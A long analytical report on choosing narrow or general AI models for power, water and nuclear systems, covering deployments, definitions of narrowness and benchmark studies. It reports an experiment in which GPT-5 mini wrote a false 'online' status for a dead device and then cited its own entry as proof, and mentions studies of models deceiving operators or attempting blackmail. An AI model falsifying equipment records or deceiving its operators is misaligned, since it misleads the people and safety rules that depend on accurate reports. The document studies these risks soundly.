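# Narrow or General AI Models for Critical Infrastructure

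## Control systems and the AI used in them

Critical infrastructure is the equipment that a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, water works, pipelines and nuclear reactors. Its operators have used computers for decades to start pumps, open valves and trip breakers, and they are now adding AI models to that work. Some of these models are general, which means they were trained on broad data and the same model can summarise a contract, write software and answer questions about a pump. Others are narrow, which here means able to do one job or a small family of jobs, such as forecasting tomorrow's demand for electricity. Engineers and AI safety researchers disagree about which kind is safer for a given task. The choice matters because a wrong output can cause a flood, a blackout or an injury.

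### From the sensor to the office

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, so a fault in it can move something heavy, hot or under pressure. Information technology (IT), or office computing, handles records and messages, and a fault there usually produces a wrong record.

For example, a pumping station might lift treated water from a valley main to a hilltop tank, which feeds a town below by gravity. A sensor measures the water level in the tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer in a cabinet beside the pumps, reads that measurement and follows fixed rules. It starts a pump when the level falls below two metres, stops it at four, and stops it immediately if the motor overheats. The controller can do this without a person or an outside network. In a control room some miles away, an operator monitors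 the tank, pumps and alarms through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, and can start a pump by hand or change the two water-level limits. A database called a historian stores years of readings. The utility's business network, which handles billing, work orders, electricity purchasing and email, sits beyond the historian. A substation has a similar layout, with breakers and voltages in place of pumps and water levels.

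Engineers draw such a site as a stack of levels, from 0 at the equipment to 5 at the corporate network, and call the scheme the Purdue Model. In December 2025 the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance with seven partner agencies on bringing AI into OT, and listed the established and possible uses level by level. Set against the pumping station, their list looks like this:

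| Purdue level | In the pumping station | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump motor, valve | A source of data: readings that help to train predictive models or show up large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC in the cabinet | Small, ready-trained predictive models in some newer controllers, for spotting anomalies, balancing load or keeping a known safe state |
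| 2: local supervision | The SCADA screen | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | The historian | Predictive models that estimate when equipment will need maintenance, and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, work orders, power purchasing | Language models and agents for office processes; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including the detection of attacks |

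A predictive model in this setting takes measurements, such as vibration, temperature and motor current, and outputs a number or a label. A large language model (LLM) takes a request in ordinary language and produces text. An AI agent is software that uses such models to act on its own, for instance by querying the maintenance database and then filing a work order.

The agencies describe the split, with predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, as typical, not as a rule. Several of the difficulties they list help explain it. Control equipment often works to strict time limits that an AI system may miss. Developers of language models usually build some randomness into the output, so the same question can get different answers, which is more of a problem in a pump controller than in an email draft. A model on the business network can also work on data exported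 from the control network. The agencies prefer arrangements in which the OT side pushes data outward, so that the AI system has no standing connection back to the equipment. They also advise owners to limit how far any AI controls equipment without a person in the loop, and they consider LLMs almost certainly unsuited to safety decisions.

Vendors of control equipment have begun to ship devices with AI built in, so a utility can acquire a model at level 1 or 2 by replacing an old device. Some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. Much of the automation at the lower levels, though, involves no learning at all. The rule that starts the pump at two metres, for example, is a few lines of logic that an engineer wrote and can read. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask owners to check whether an established tool of this sort would meet their needs before they turn to a newer one.

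### How a model gets its abilities

Most current AI models, large or small, are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of differing strength. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights. They hold what the model has learned, so anyone who copies the weights has copied the model.

Training sets a model's weights. The model produces an answer to an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over many examples. A model that predicts pump failures might be trained on a few years of readings from one utility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) states that the first and largest stage of training a leading general model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and that developing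 such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A utility that wants a language model therefore nearly always starts from one that another organisation has trained.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A utility might fine-tune a general model on its own manuals and repair records so that the model uses the correct name for each valve. The model gets better at the chosen subject and usually keeps much of what it could do before.

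Distillation trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger and more capable. The student can then run on modest hardware. The method can require little data. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by leading models.

Pruning deletes the parts of a model that contribute little to the intended task, either single weights or whole groups of units. The pruned model is smaller and faster. Engineers often train it a little more to recover lost performance.

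Unlearning is further training meant to remove a chosen ability or body of knowledge from a model. One common method reverses the usual training on the unwanted material, adjusting the weights to make the model's answers worse, while continuing normal training on everything else.

### What utilities run in 2026

Nobody has a full count of AI uses in critical infrastructure. In September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, ordered them to file a complete inventory of their AI uses because the extent of such systems "remains unclear", as quoted in Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. The named cases below come mostly from utilities and their suppliers, who have reasons to describe them favorably.

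The largest reported saving comes from dispatch, the decision about which power plants run, when, and how hard. NextEra Energy built a tool called Grid Composer and uses it across Florida Power & Light's generating fleet. The tool combines live measurements, demand data and generation profiles, which the company estimates at roughly half a trillion data points a day, and compares staff's manual dispatch decisions with an optimised alternative. It also helps schedule outages for plant repairs. The president of NextEra Analytics said at a media event on September 2 that the tool had saved customers more than $20 million so far in the year, according to Power Magazine's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*. Both NextEra, which sells the underlying tools to other utilities, and Google Cloud, which hosted the event and whose platform the tools run on, have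 a commercial interest in the claim. The figure also depends on an estimate of what staff would have decided without the tool, and Power Magazine reports no method for that estimate. The figure is better read as a sign that NextEra finds the tool worth using than as a measurement of savings.

As described, Grid Composer advises people, though advice that a dispatcher routinely follows comes close to control. Its task is specialised, but it is built on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google's product for building agents. Power Magazine does not report how much of the optimisation is done by a general model and how much by conventional mathematical software. Products of this kind are hard to classify as general or narrow, because the buyer sees a tool for one job that may run on a model capable of thousands.

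Load forecasting, the prediction of how much electricity customers will use, is a clearer example of specialisation. According to Google Cloud's partnership announcement (2026), Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, is adopting WeatherNext 2, a Google weather model that can produce hundreds of possible forecasts in under a minute and looks up to 15 days ahead. The two organisations are building a version that accounts for the utility's territory, including two man-made lakes big enough to have their own microclimates. Staff at the utility use the weather forecasts to decide how much power to arrange, and the model does not control any equipment.

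Santee Cooper's finance chief, Tami Wilson, said that an error of one degree can shift the utility's needs by about 100 megawatts and cost up to $100,000 an hour. These figures imply a price of $1,000 per megawatt-hour, which is typical of severe shortages, so the $100,000 applies to the worst hours of a very cold day. The savings of "millions of dollars a year" are also only what the forecast could bring. Google Cloud's announcement also says that a separate AI tool should cut the time needed to run financial scenarios by up to 75 per cent, but that figure calls for even more caution because Power Magazine reported that the utility had not yet tested the tool in production.

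The same utility, Santee Cooper, is giving staff in other departments several hundred Gemini Enterprise licences so they can query its internal systems in plain language. This is general AI on the business network, where the agencies' table would put it. Wilson told reporters that the utility would also use agents to carry out multi-step processes autonomously, while accountability and risk management stayed with people. The utility declined to tell Utility Dive which processes the agents would carry out.

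Maintenance is a more ordinary and more widespread use. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) lists ranking maintenance jobs and forecasting demand as current applications, and adds that uneven and unauditable outputs hold back wider use. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, says it uses AI to find possible equipment faults before they affect customers. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone footage for trees growing too near its lines. Neither has published figures on how well this works. Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC gives a hypothetical example of how such a tool fits into a plant. A model reads sensor data and repair records from an industrial generator and is meant to give 30 days' warning of a failure. It has read-only access to the control data, and maintenance staff receive its recommendation and decide what to do. Their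 main worry is that a false prediction will lead them to replace sound equipment too early. Models for such work are typically predictive and specialised.

Older equipment limits the use of AI in control systems. Sean Burri, an infrastructure engineer at Dominion Energy writing in a personal capacity for Utility Dive, says many utilities still run supervisory systems designed decades ago, which cannot handle the fast data streams that modern analysis needs.

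At nuclear plants, the visible use of AI is document search. The Diablo Canyon plant in California, which supplies about 8 per cent of the state's electricity, was the first in the United States to use generative AI on site. Its tool, Neutron Enterprise, from the start-up Atomic Canyon, finds and summarises passages in the plant's records. Maureen Zawalick, a vice president at the plant's owner PG&E, called it a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker", as The Markup reported in *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). She estimated that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching records, the working time of seven or eight people. In Business Insider (2026), she estimated that the tool could cut the time needed to gather the papers for one valve repair from the typical 180 days to 40. Both numbers are the customer's own estimates, and the second is a projection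 from a single job.

The product's search uses specialised models, which Atomic Canyon trained for nuclear documents on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to ORNL's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. The training data comprised more than 53 million pages from the US nuclear regulator, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. The company says these models handle nuclear terms and acronyms in ways that general-purpose AI cannot, but offers no comparison to support this. It has since opened a wider assistant to the country's commercial plants, after a six-month pilot with participants including Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. It is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, which would bring the tool closer to the machinery. When PG&E announced the first installation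 in November 2024, executives at the plant and at Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that the tool might eventually play a more direct part in plant operations.

None of these accounts describes a model that operates utility equipment by itself. The closest example is on the customer's side of the meter, where software from Emerald AI links utilities and data centres. When a utility asks for a cut in consumption, the software turns the request into targets for computing, cooling and batteries, within limits both parties agreed beforehand. But the firm's head of product told Utility Dive that the platform "does not directly control utility or data center operations" and that utilities keep full authority over dispatch.

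### One task, two kinds of model

Suppose the owner of the hilltop tank wants a month's warning before a pump bearing fails. If a simple vibration alarm gives enough notice, the owner does not need AI. If it does not, one option is to connect a general model to the historian, the manuals and the work orders. This model could read a technician's note that somebody moved the sensor last week, explain its warning in plain words, and take on other jobs later. It would also have abilities the job does not require, such as writing code. The other option is a narrow model that takes in vibration, temperature and current and returns the chance of failure. An engineer could train it from scratch on pump data or cut it down from a larger model, but it could not read the technician's note. The owner has to choose which model to connect to the pump's data and how close to the controller to place it.

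## What counts as a narrow model, and the argument for using one

When a supplier offers the owner of the hilltop tank a "narrow" model for the pump bearings, "narrow" could mean any of four things. All four versions might show the same chance of failure, but they differ in what the weights contain or in the system around the model. Those differences affect what could happen if somebody sent the model an unexpected input or connected it to other equipment.

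### Four senses of "narrow"

A domain-trained model starts from random weights and learns only from one field's data. For the bearing, that would be years of sensor readings. Such a model cannot write software or answer an email because nothing in its training taught it to, so the owner doesn't have to trust that an engineer found and deleted those abilities. Lacking them is little evidence of how well the model does its one job. A bearing model fed readings from a different make of pump will usually still output a number, with no sign that the number is worthless. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) argue for using such models in safety-critical work, and their definition requires "explicit incompetence" outside the domain. They concede that a developer has to engineer that behaviour separately, with a mechanism that makes the model abstain.

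A developer makes a cut-down model from a general one by pruning it, applying unlearning, or distilling the wanted ability into a smaller student. The buyer gets a model that did badly at the unwanted tasks in the developer's tests. Those results alone do not show whether the abilities were removed or only suppressed, meaning that the weights still hold most of them. An attacker or a careless round of fine-tuning could bring suppressed abilities back.

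A topic-bound model is a general model that its developer has fine-tuned, or simply instructed, to stay on one subject. It will mostly do so when users ask ordinary questions. But an instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and many general abilities survive fine-tuning, so an unusual request may bring them out. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that developers who want a model for one domain typically fine-tune a general one instead of training a new one.

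An action-limited model is a general model inside a system that lets through only a few kinds of output. For example, the model might be able to read the plant's data historian and file work orders but have no connection to the controller that starts the pumps. Ordinary software, permissions and wiring enforce the limit, so it holds whatever the model outputs, provided that those parts work and nobody reconfigures them. The permitted actions can still be wrong, and a mistaken work order could send a crew to take apart a working pump while another one fails.

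An owner can combine these, for instance by putting a domain-trained model behind the same restricted connection.

### Four hard cases

A load forecaster that a utility trains from scratch on its own records is domain-trained. Hydro-Québec, the Canadian hydropower utility, has used AI for load forecasting every day since 2024, and some of its hourly forecasts reach 42 days ahead, according to Verdict. But "trained on one utility's data" may describe only the last stage of a model's training. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (Bodnar, Rousseau-Rizzi and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning a weather model with 1.5 billion weights on observations from Hydro-Québec's equipment. The result is still a weather model and raises none of the concerns that a chatbot does, but a buyer who wants to know what a forecaster has learned should still ask what its starting weights were trained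 on.

Another example is a small language model that its developers pretrained on general text and then tuned for reactor control. Leitão Filho and colleagues rate this approach as a weaker form of domain restriction than training from scratch. In the terms used here, the model is topic-bound, and it is also action-limited if the surrounding software accepts only valid control settings from it. Its small size limits how much general ability it can have, but testing is needed to find out how much it does have.

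A chatbot instructed to discuss only pumps is narrow in the weakest sense. It is not narrow if "narrow" means able to do only one job, because it has the same weights as the chatbot that writes code, and deleting the instruction restores the general model.

The hardest case to classify is a forecasting model trained on time series from many industries, such as shop sales, road traffic and electricity demand. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adopts the usual definition of a foundation model, which requires broad training data and the capacity to be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The forecasting model arguably meets this definition, but it can only continue a series of numbers. Any abilities beyond what an infrastructure operator needs are limited to forecasting other series, such as shoe sales.

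Several grid models raise the same difficulty in a milder form. *PowerPM* (2024) describes a foundation model that was trained only on electricity time series and did well at diverse tasks. Microsoft's *GridFM* page presents GridSFM, a "small foundation model" that uses one set of weights for networks of any size, from a 500-bus test case to a 4,000-bus state grid (a bus is a point where lines, generators or loads meet). GridSFM also sorts operating scenarios into feasible and infeasible ones, with 95.3 per cent balanced accuracy on scenarios held back from training. A model trained on a narrow range of data can therefore have a broad range of abilities, and the safety argument is mainly about abilities.

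### The argument in six premises

The argument below is that an operator who needs AI for a task in critical infrastructure should, for safety reasons, choose a narrow model over a general one. It combines points from several authors, none of whom makes the whole case.

1. Abilities that the job does not need cause harm in control systems, or make harm more likely.
2. A developer can make a narrow model that is good enough for the job.
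3. Abilities that the developer takes out stay out.
4. The narrow model is at least as reliable at the job as a general one, rare conditions included.
5. The narrow model is easier to test and certify.
6. Limiting what a general model may do would not work as well.

If premise 1 is false, the extra abilities are harmless, and the owner of the tank gains little by giving up a model that could read the technician's note. If premise 2 is false, the owner has nothing suitable to install. If premise 3 is false, a utility gains little from paying to have hacking skills removed, because an intruder can easily restore them.

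Premise 4 is needed because choosing a narrow model could swap one hazard for another. Dangerous conditions in a control system are often unusual, such as a deep freeze or the loss of a major line, and a model with no surplus abilities could still leave a town without water by misjudging them. The owner needs to know beforehand that the model can handle these conditions, but records of them are scarce, so without the testing advantage in premise 5 the owner may have no good grounds for believing premise 4. The first five premises could all be true and the conclusion could still fail, because if a general model behind a read-only connection were just as safe, the owner would have no safety reason to prefer the narrow one.

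The argument doesn't need premise 3 when the model is domain-trained, because nobody removed anything from it. A defender could also argue for a weaker conclusion, such as that narrow models deserve a trial, which would need fewer premises. The full conclusion covers narrow models however developers make them, and it needs all six premises.

The argument also depends on "narrow" keeping one meaning throughout. In the conclusion, the word must mean domain-trained or cut-down, because topic-bound and action-limited models are the alternatives rejected in premise 6.

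| Premise | Senses of "narrow" it concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. Extra abilities cause harm | Topic-bound and action-limited models, which keep those abilities; cut-down models if the removal was incomplete |
| 2. A good enough narrow model is possible | Domain-trained and cut-down models |
| 3. What is taken out stays out | Cut-down models; topic-bound ones if the seller presents fine-tuning as removal |
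| 4. At least as reliable | Domain-trained and cut-down models, above all in conditions missing from their training data |
| 5. Easier to test and certify | Domain-trained models most clearly; cut-down ones if premise 3 holds |
| 6. Limits on a general model fall short | Topic-bound and action-limited models, which are the limits in question |

### Who defends which premises

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, made a short version of this argument in the New York Times in 2025, in a passage reprinted as *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*. He wrote that the industry cannot guarantee that generative systems will follow their safety instructions, and pointed to studies in which such systems deceived their operators or tried blackmail. He argued that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's driving software will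 not misbehave in that way because "their operating parameters are much narrower". This supports premise 1, and also supports premise 6 where the limit is only an instruction.

It does not reach premise 4, and one of Carchidi's own examples shows why. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, Carchidi (2026) describes a power cut that disabled traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025. Some Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on, and the company suspended service for the day. Stopping may be a tolerable response for a car, but a pump that supplies a town cannot always stop so safely.

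Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous abilities, and that their inner workings may be easier to understand and their properties easier to verify. They add that acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills, so a collection of narrow tools might leave people more firmly in control. These are their reasons for studying the subject. Their experiments concern how to make narrow models, not whether such models cause fewer accidents.

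Leitão Filho and colleagues, most of whom work at the Brazilian company Aia Context, make the boldest claim for premise 4. They conjecture that R × C ≤ f(B), where R is a model's reliability within its domain, C is the range of domains it covers, and f(B) is a ceiling that rises with the computing budget B. On a fixed budget, a developer at the ceiling could widen coverage only by giving up reliability. They also argue that a narrow model can learn from validated physics simulations, whereas a general one picks up the errors in web text along with the facts. They acknowledge that the conjecture is unproven. Their demonstration is a model with 37.5 million parameters that handles beam-bending calculations.

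Some evidence from power systems goes against the argument for narrow models. *Unlocking Multi-Task Electric Energy System Intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment in which one model learned to set generator outputs, classify faults and locate faults, with as much data for each task as a single-task model had received. It did no worse than the single-task models, though three related tasks cover far less than a chatbot can do.

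The strongest support for premise 5 comes from *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written by Khlaaf and Myers West at the AI Now Institute and mainly about military systems. They argue that safety engineers can assess a system only for a stated use in a stated setting. Aviation regulators, for instance, approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no test for vehicles in general. They add that training a model for general tasks "only expands the failure modes" that engineers must allow for, which also supports premise 1. But their remedy is to test for each specific use, and an operator could in principle test a general model in one fixed role. They also warn that deep neural networks cannot handle situations unlike their training data, which applies as much to a small network trained on one pump as to a large one.

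*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) supports only part of the case for narrow AI. It proposes that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, instead of one all-purpose agent. Drexler argues that stable products built for one purpose lend themselves to extensive testing before use, but he does not want to restrict what they know. His example is translation, where the task ends once the text is translated. Knowledge of chemistry or history should improve the translation without widening the task. If he is right, premise 1 is too broad, because surplus knowledge is harmless or even useful when the task has firm limits. He adds that the same understanding could bring enormous risks in a system pursuing unconstrained profit. His reassurance therefore applies better to estimating the chance that a bearing fails, which is closer to translation, than to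 running a whole water network at the lowest cost, which is more open-ended.

Carchidi says the old division between "narrow" and "general" models now looks "quaint". He objects that complex machine-learning models come with no guarantees of performance, meaning accurate outputs and the same output for the same input. He recommends that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic.

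This is a serious objection to the claim that narrowness makes a model safe, but a weaker one to the claim that a narrow model is safer than a general one. Much of Carchidi's evidence concerns language models, and narrow and general models tend to differ in consistency. A small predictive model normally returns the same number for the same readings, while a chatbot's answers can vary. Knowing which kind a model is therefore helps an owner judge how consistent its output will be, but not whether it is right.

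### The case for broader models on the grid

*A Perspective on Foundation Models for the Electric Power Grid* (Hamann and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case against building a separate model for every job. The paper, by a group from IBM, Hydro-Québec, US national laboratories and several universities, proposes "GridFMs", foundation models that learn from grid data. A developer trains the model to fill in hidden parts of the data, and each user then fine-tunes it with a small number of labelled examples. According to Enlit World's *Grid foundational models emerging*, IBM leads a project to build such models as open-source software, and Hydro-Québec is taking part. Some of these advocates therefore have a stake in the answer.

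Part of their case is that many of the roughly 3,200 utilities in the United States may not have enough data to train a good model alone, but they could all fine-tune a shared one on their private records. Utilities also increasingly forecast demand at individual transformers, which is costly because it takes so many separate models. A foundation model spreads the cost of pretraining across all its uses, including ones too small to justify a model of their own. This challenges premise 2 for small operators.

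Speed is another part of the argument for a narrow model. Planners test a grid by simulating the loss of each line in turn, which takes 1,000 calculations for 1,000 lines. Testing every pair of lines takes 499,500. A model 1,000 times faster than a conventional solver would test every pair in about the time of 500 ordinary calculations, so planners could examine combinations of failures that they now have to skip. Hamann and colleagues expect a speed-up of that order or better, though they base this on test grids of up to 118 buses.

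Their argument also applies to rare conditions. They report that conventional short-term load forecasts have become less accurate over the past decade, partly because customers' habits and the weather now differ from the historical data. A model trained on many grids, and eventually on weather, market data and text, might perform better than one trained only on a single utility's past data, which would count against premise 4.

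GridFMs pose a difficulty for grid operators, who prefer models whose reasoning they can follow, and an attacker could use one to infer sensitive facts about a power system. For power-flow calculations, an engineer can immediately check each answer against the equations of physics, but other uses would need agreed tests on unfamiliar scenarios.

Part of the proposal has now been built. IBM Research has released GENCO, an open-source neural solver that uses one shared internal representation for three kinds of steady-state grid analysis. Its developers validated it on a year of SCADA data from Hydro-Québec's 1,200-bus network, according to Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality*. *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) goes further. It keeps one component fixed across four tasks, including assessing whether a grid will stay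 stable after a disturbance, and trains a separate module for each.

None of these models can draft an email or write an exploit. They are more general than a single-purpose forecaster, but they are domain-trained in the sense that matters for premise 1. Much of the apparent dispute is therefore about how broad a model should be within one field, and a supporter of narrow models could accept most of what Hamann and colleagues want. The agreement would end if developers carried out the long-term plan to add text and other kinds of data until the model became general in the ordinary sense. Even some supporters of foundation models have doubts about going that far. *Foundation Twins* (2026) argues that one large model may not be enough for power systems, and proposes several specialised ones working together.

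For language models, *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) takes a middle position. It proposes that operators compare whole systems, in which a small local model handles routine requests and passes the rest to a larger model or a person. Each system is scored as U − λ(C + Σ pₖLₖ). U is the value of the correctly finished work, C is the cost of computing, retries and human review, pₖ is the probability of each kind of failure, and Lₖ is the damage it does. The factor λ converts costs into the same units as value. Severe harms are excluded from the sum; the operator sets a maximum probability for each one and rules out any system that exceeds it, however cheap or useful it is.

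On this view, the owner of the tank does not have to use one kind of model for everything. A small bearing model could handle the daily readings, and a general model or an engineer could handle the unusual ones. This works only if something recognises the unusual readings, which a domain-trained model does not do unless somebody builds in that ability.

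## Whether a general model's extra abilities cause harm in control systems

The argument for narrow models starts from the claim that abilities a job does not need cause harm in control systems, or make harm more likely. An AI model at the hilltop tank could do damage by four routes:

- Honest error: the model attempts its job and gets it wrong, for instance by underestimating tomorrow's demand so that the tank runs dry.
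- Manipulation: an outsider feeds the model misleading inputs, and its outputs change to suit the outsider.
- Going off task: the model pursues something other than its job, for instance by making a fault report look better while the fault remains.
- Theft or misuse: somebody copies the model's weights, or breaks into the utility's network and uses the model installed there.

Premise 1 is true only if at least one of these routes depends on surplus abilities. One way to check is to ask whether the same harm could still happen with a model that can do the job and nothing else.

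A model's abilities come from its weights, while the surrounding software grants its permissions, such as a login to the pump controller. A model that writes excellent code cannot alter a controller it has no connection to. Many of the possible harms therefore require both the ability and the permission.

### Honest error

Language models make a kind of mistake that conventional engineering software does not. Developers train them mainly to predict the next piece of a text, and nothing in that training forces the numbers they produce to obey the laws of physics. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that correct and invented values appear in the same confident prose, so an operator has to rerun the calculation to tell them apart. In one of their case studies, a language model drew up charging schedules for electric cars, first alone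 and then with an optimisation program doing the arithmetic. With the program, the shortfall in energy delivered to the cars was 7.5 to 9.5 times smaller. The model's extra abilities had no obvious part in the shortfall. It lacked an ability the job required, which the optimisation program supplied.

In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026), Oregon State University engineers Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez told nine general language models to run a house through a power cut as a grid operator would run a network. The devices were simulated, but the models controlled them through Home Assistant, which runs in millions of real homes and gave the models more than 90 tools.

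The test covered the time before, during and after the power cut. The model received four hours' warning, one hour's warning or none. A well-prepared model would use the time to charge the household's electric car, whose battery would then power the house. During the cut, the model had to keep critical devices running, such as a medical breathing machine, and leave at least 30 per cent in the battery in case the family had to evacuate. When the power returned, the devices came back in random states, with some off, some on the wrong settings and some not responding. The model then had to return each device to its earlier state, critical ones first, within ten minutes and 30 steps.

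The engineers used 15 sets of starting conditions for each warning period. They ran every case with two prompts, one they wrote themselves and one from GEPA, a program that automatically rewrites a prompt to improve a model's results. That made 810 runs. The table gives averages over the three warning periods, with the result for the original prompt first and the optimised prompt second.

| Model | Faults fixed (%) | Critical demand met (%) | Battery left (%) |
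|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96 → 94 | 93 → 77 | 15 → 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94 → 94 | 84 → 62 | 20 → 28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82 → 85 | 96 → 88 | 8 → 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81 → 89 | 96 → 85 | 16 → 20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76 → 72 | 93 → 94 | 9 → 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56 → 29 | 95 → 87 | 7 → 15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 → 4 | 92 → 94 | 7 → 7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 30 → 23 | 93 → 91 | 7 → 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20 → 13 | 93 → 89 | 6 → 8 |

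The best models were good at repairs. Qwen3.8-27B, which fixed 94 per cent of the faults, needs only about 14 gigabytes of memory, so it could run on a home computer with the internet down. The models were worse at preparing for the power cut. With the original prompt and four hours' warning, three models added between 34 and 40 percentage points of charge to the car. The other six added 20, which is about what the charger delivers if nobody changes its settings, so they apparently gained nothing from the warning. Only the three that charged faster had enough charge left, on average, to evacuate when the cut ended.

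Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez sorted the failures into six types, four of which look like incompetence. In cases of inaction, a model identified the situation correctly but did nothing. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, reported that it had no tool for charging the car, although the tool was on its list. In cases of false assumption, a model relied on its own earlier notes over the device's history. Some models applied a rule in the wrong context. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept following an instruction meant for the outage after the power came back, which left the car uncharged. Others had trouble finding or using the right tool. A narrower model would avoid these failures only if it were also better at the job.

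The fifth type, role drift, does involve surplus ability. GPT-5 nano received a disaster alert before the cut, treated it as a fault in the alert software, and wrote a bug report instead of preparing the house. This is the study's clearest case of an unneeded ability interfering with the job, since a model with no knowledge of software development could not have made the mistake. But a model that narrow might not have been able to read the alert either. For this part of the job, a fixed rule that sets the charger to its maximum whenever a warning arrives would have done as well as the best models.

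The sixth type, which the engineers call safety concerns, includes a case in which a model switched off the fridge even though it was labeled critical. In a more worrying case, a television's smart plug did not reconnect after the outage, and GPT-5 mini tried to repair it. The model then sent a message directly to the system that carries device reports, changing the plug's recorded status to "online". Later it checked that status and took its own entry as proof that the plug was working, although the plug was still dead.

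Nobody is hurt when a television stays off, but a similar false entry for a breathing machine or a security camera would mislead every person and automatic rule that relied on the record. At the hilltop tank, it would be like a model writing "4.0 metres" into the historian because the level sensor had stopped responding. Restoring equipment means sending it commands, which never requires a model to overwrite the record of whether the equipment responded. The false entry therefore depended on an ability and a permission that the model didn't need, since it could compose a raw status message and was allowed to publish it. Removing either one would have prevented the false entry.

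With the optimised prompt, six of the nine models left more charge in the car but met less of the critical demand. The trade-off was steepest for Qwen3.8-27B with no warning, which met 47 per cent of critical demand instead of 75, while the battery reserve rose from 7 to 16. A family about to flee a wildfire might accept that, but one caring for someone on a breathing machine would not. Surplus abilities do not explain the trade-off, because any controller with one battery and two uses for it has to favour one of them. A narrow controller tuned to the wrong balance would have the same problem.

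Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested language models on a single house and did not compare them with a fixed script or a purpose-built controller. Their results show how general models fail at this job, but not whether a narrower system would have failed less.

### Against simple scripts

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) did include scripts. The task was one that grid planners face, finding the pairs of failures that would hurt a grid most. The test grid has 39 buses, plus 46 lines and transformers that might fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs. Each agent could run an exact check on only 80 pairs, then had to report the 20 it considered most severe. The researchers repeated the test on eight variants of the grid with different loads and generator outputs. An agent's main score was the share of the 20 worst pairs that it had both checked and reported.

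The winning script ranks pairs by how heavily loaded their lines are before anything fails. It scored 0.519, finding about ten of the worst 20 pairs. GPT-5.5, the best of four language models, scored 0.300, finding six of the 20, and its results varied widely between variants. Qwen3.5 scored 0.081, about the same as picking pairs at random. Mistral-Nemo-12B stopped after checking 28 pairs on average and scored 0.013. Command-R-35B found some severe pairs but submitted its report in only one of the eight variants, and scored 0.019.

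GPT-5.5 could have matched the script. It had a tool that gave the same ranking, so it only needed to check the top 80 pairs and report the worst. The agents could also have proposed changes to generator output to ease the overloads. No language model tried this, but one of the scripts did and reduced the violations by about 8 per cent.

Mylonas and colleagues describe the test as a pilot, not a final ranking of models. For example, it leaves out voltage limits, which a real security study has to include. Even so, the result supports a modest case for narrow tools, since a few lines of engineering logic outperformed GPT-5.5, a general model, on a small, well-defined job. The result gives no reason to think that GPT-5.5's other abilities hurt its performance.

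Many jobs at a utility are less well defined. For *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?*, Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues (2026) wrote 243 tasks modelled on the work of analysts in US electricity markets. An easy task is to find the fees at each stage of connecting a power plant to New York's grid. A hard one is to work out how much a battery in west Texas could cost and still return 13 per cent a year over 15 years. Seven language models attempted the tasks with specialised tools, including live market data, tariff databases and a program that optimises battery revenue. Each answer's score was the median of the grades given by three language models, two of which were also among the seven tested.

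Average accuracy ranged from 38 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 62 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Pro. GPT-5.2 scored 57 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 56. GPT-5.2 failed to give a usable answer on 0.8 per cent of tasks, the lowest share, and DeepSeek V3.2 on 20.2 per cent, the highest. The graders gave higher marks for method, between 3.4 and 3.9 out of 5, so the models often planned the work sensibly but got the figures wrong. These scores probably understate what a utility could get by late 2026, because Akinpelu and colleagues ran all seven models on a low-reasoning setting to limit cost, and at least one developer, OpenAI, has since released newer models.

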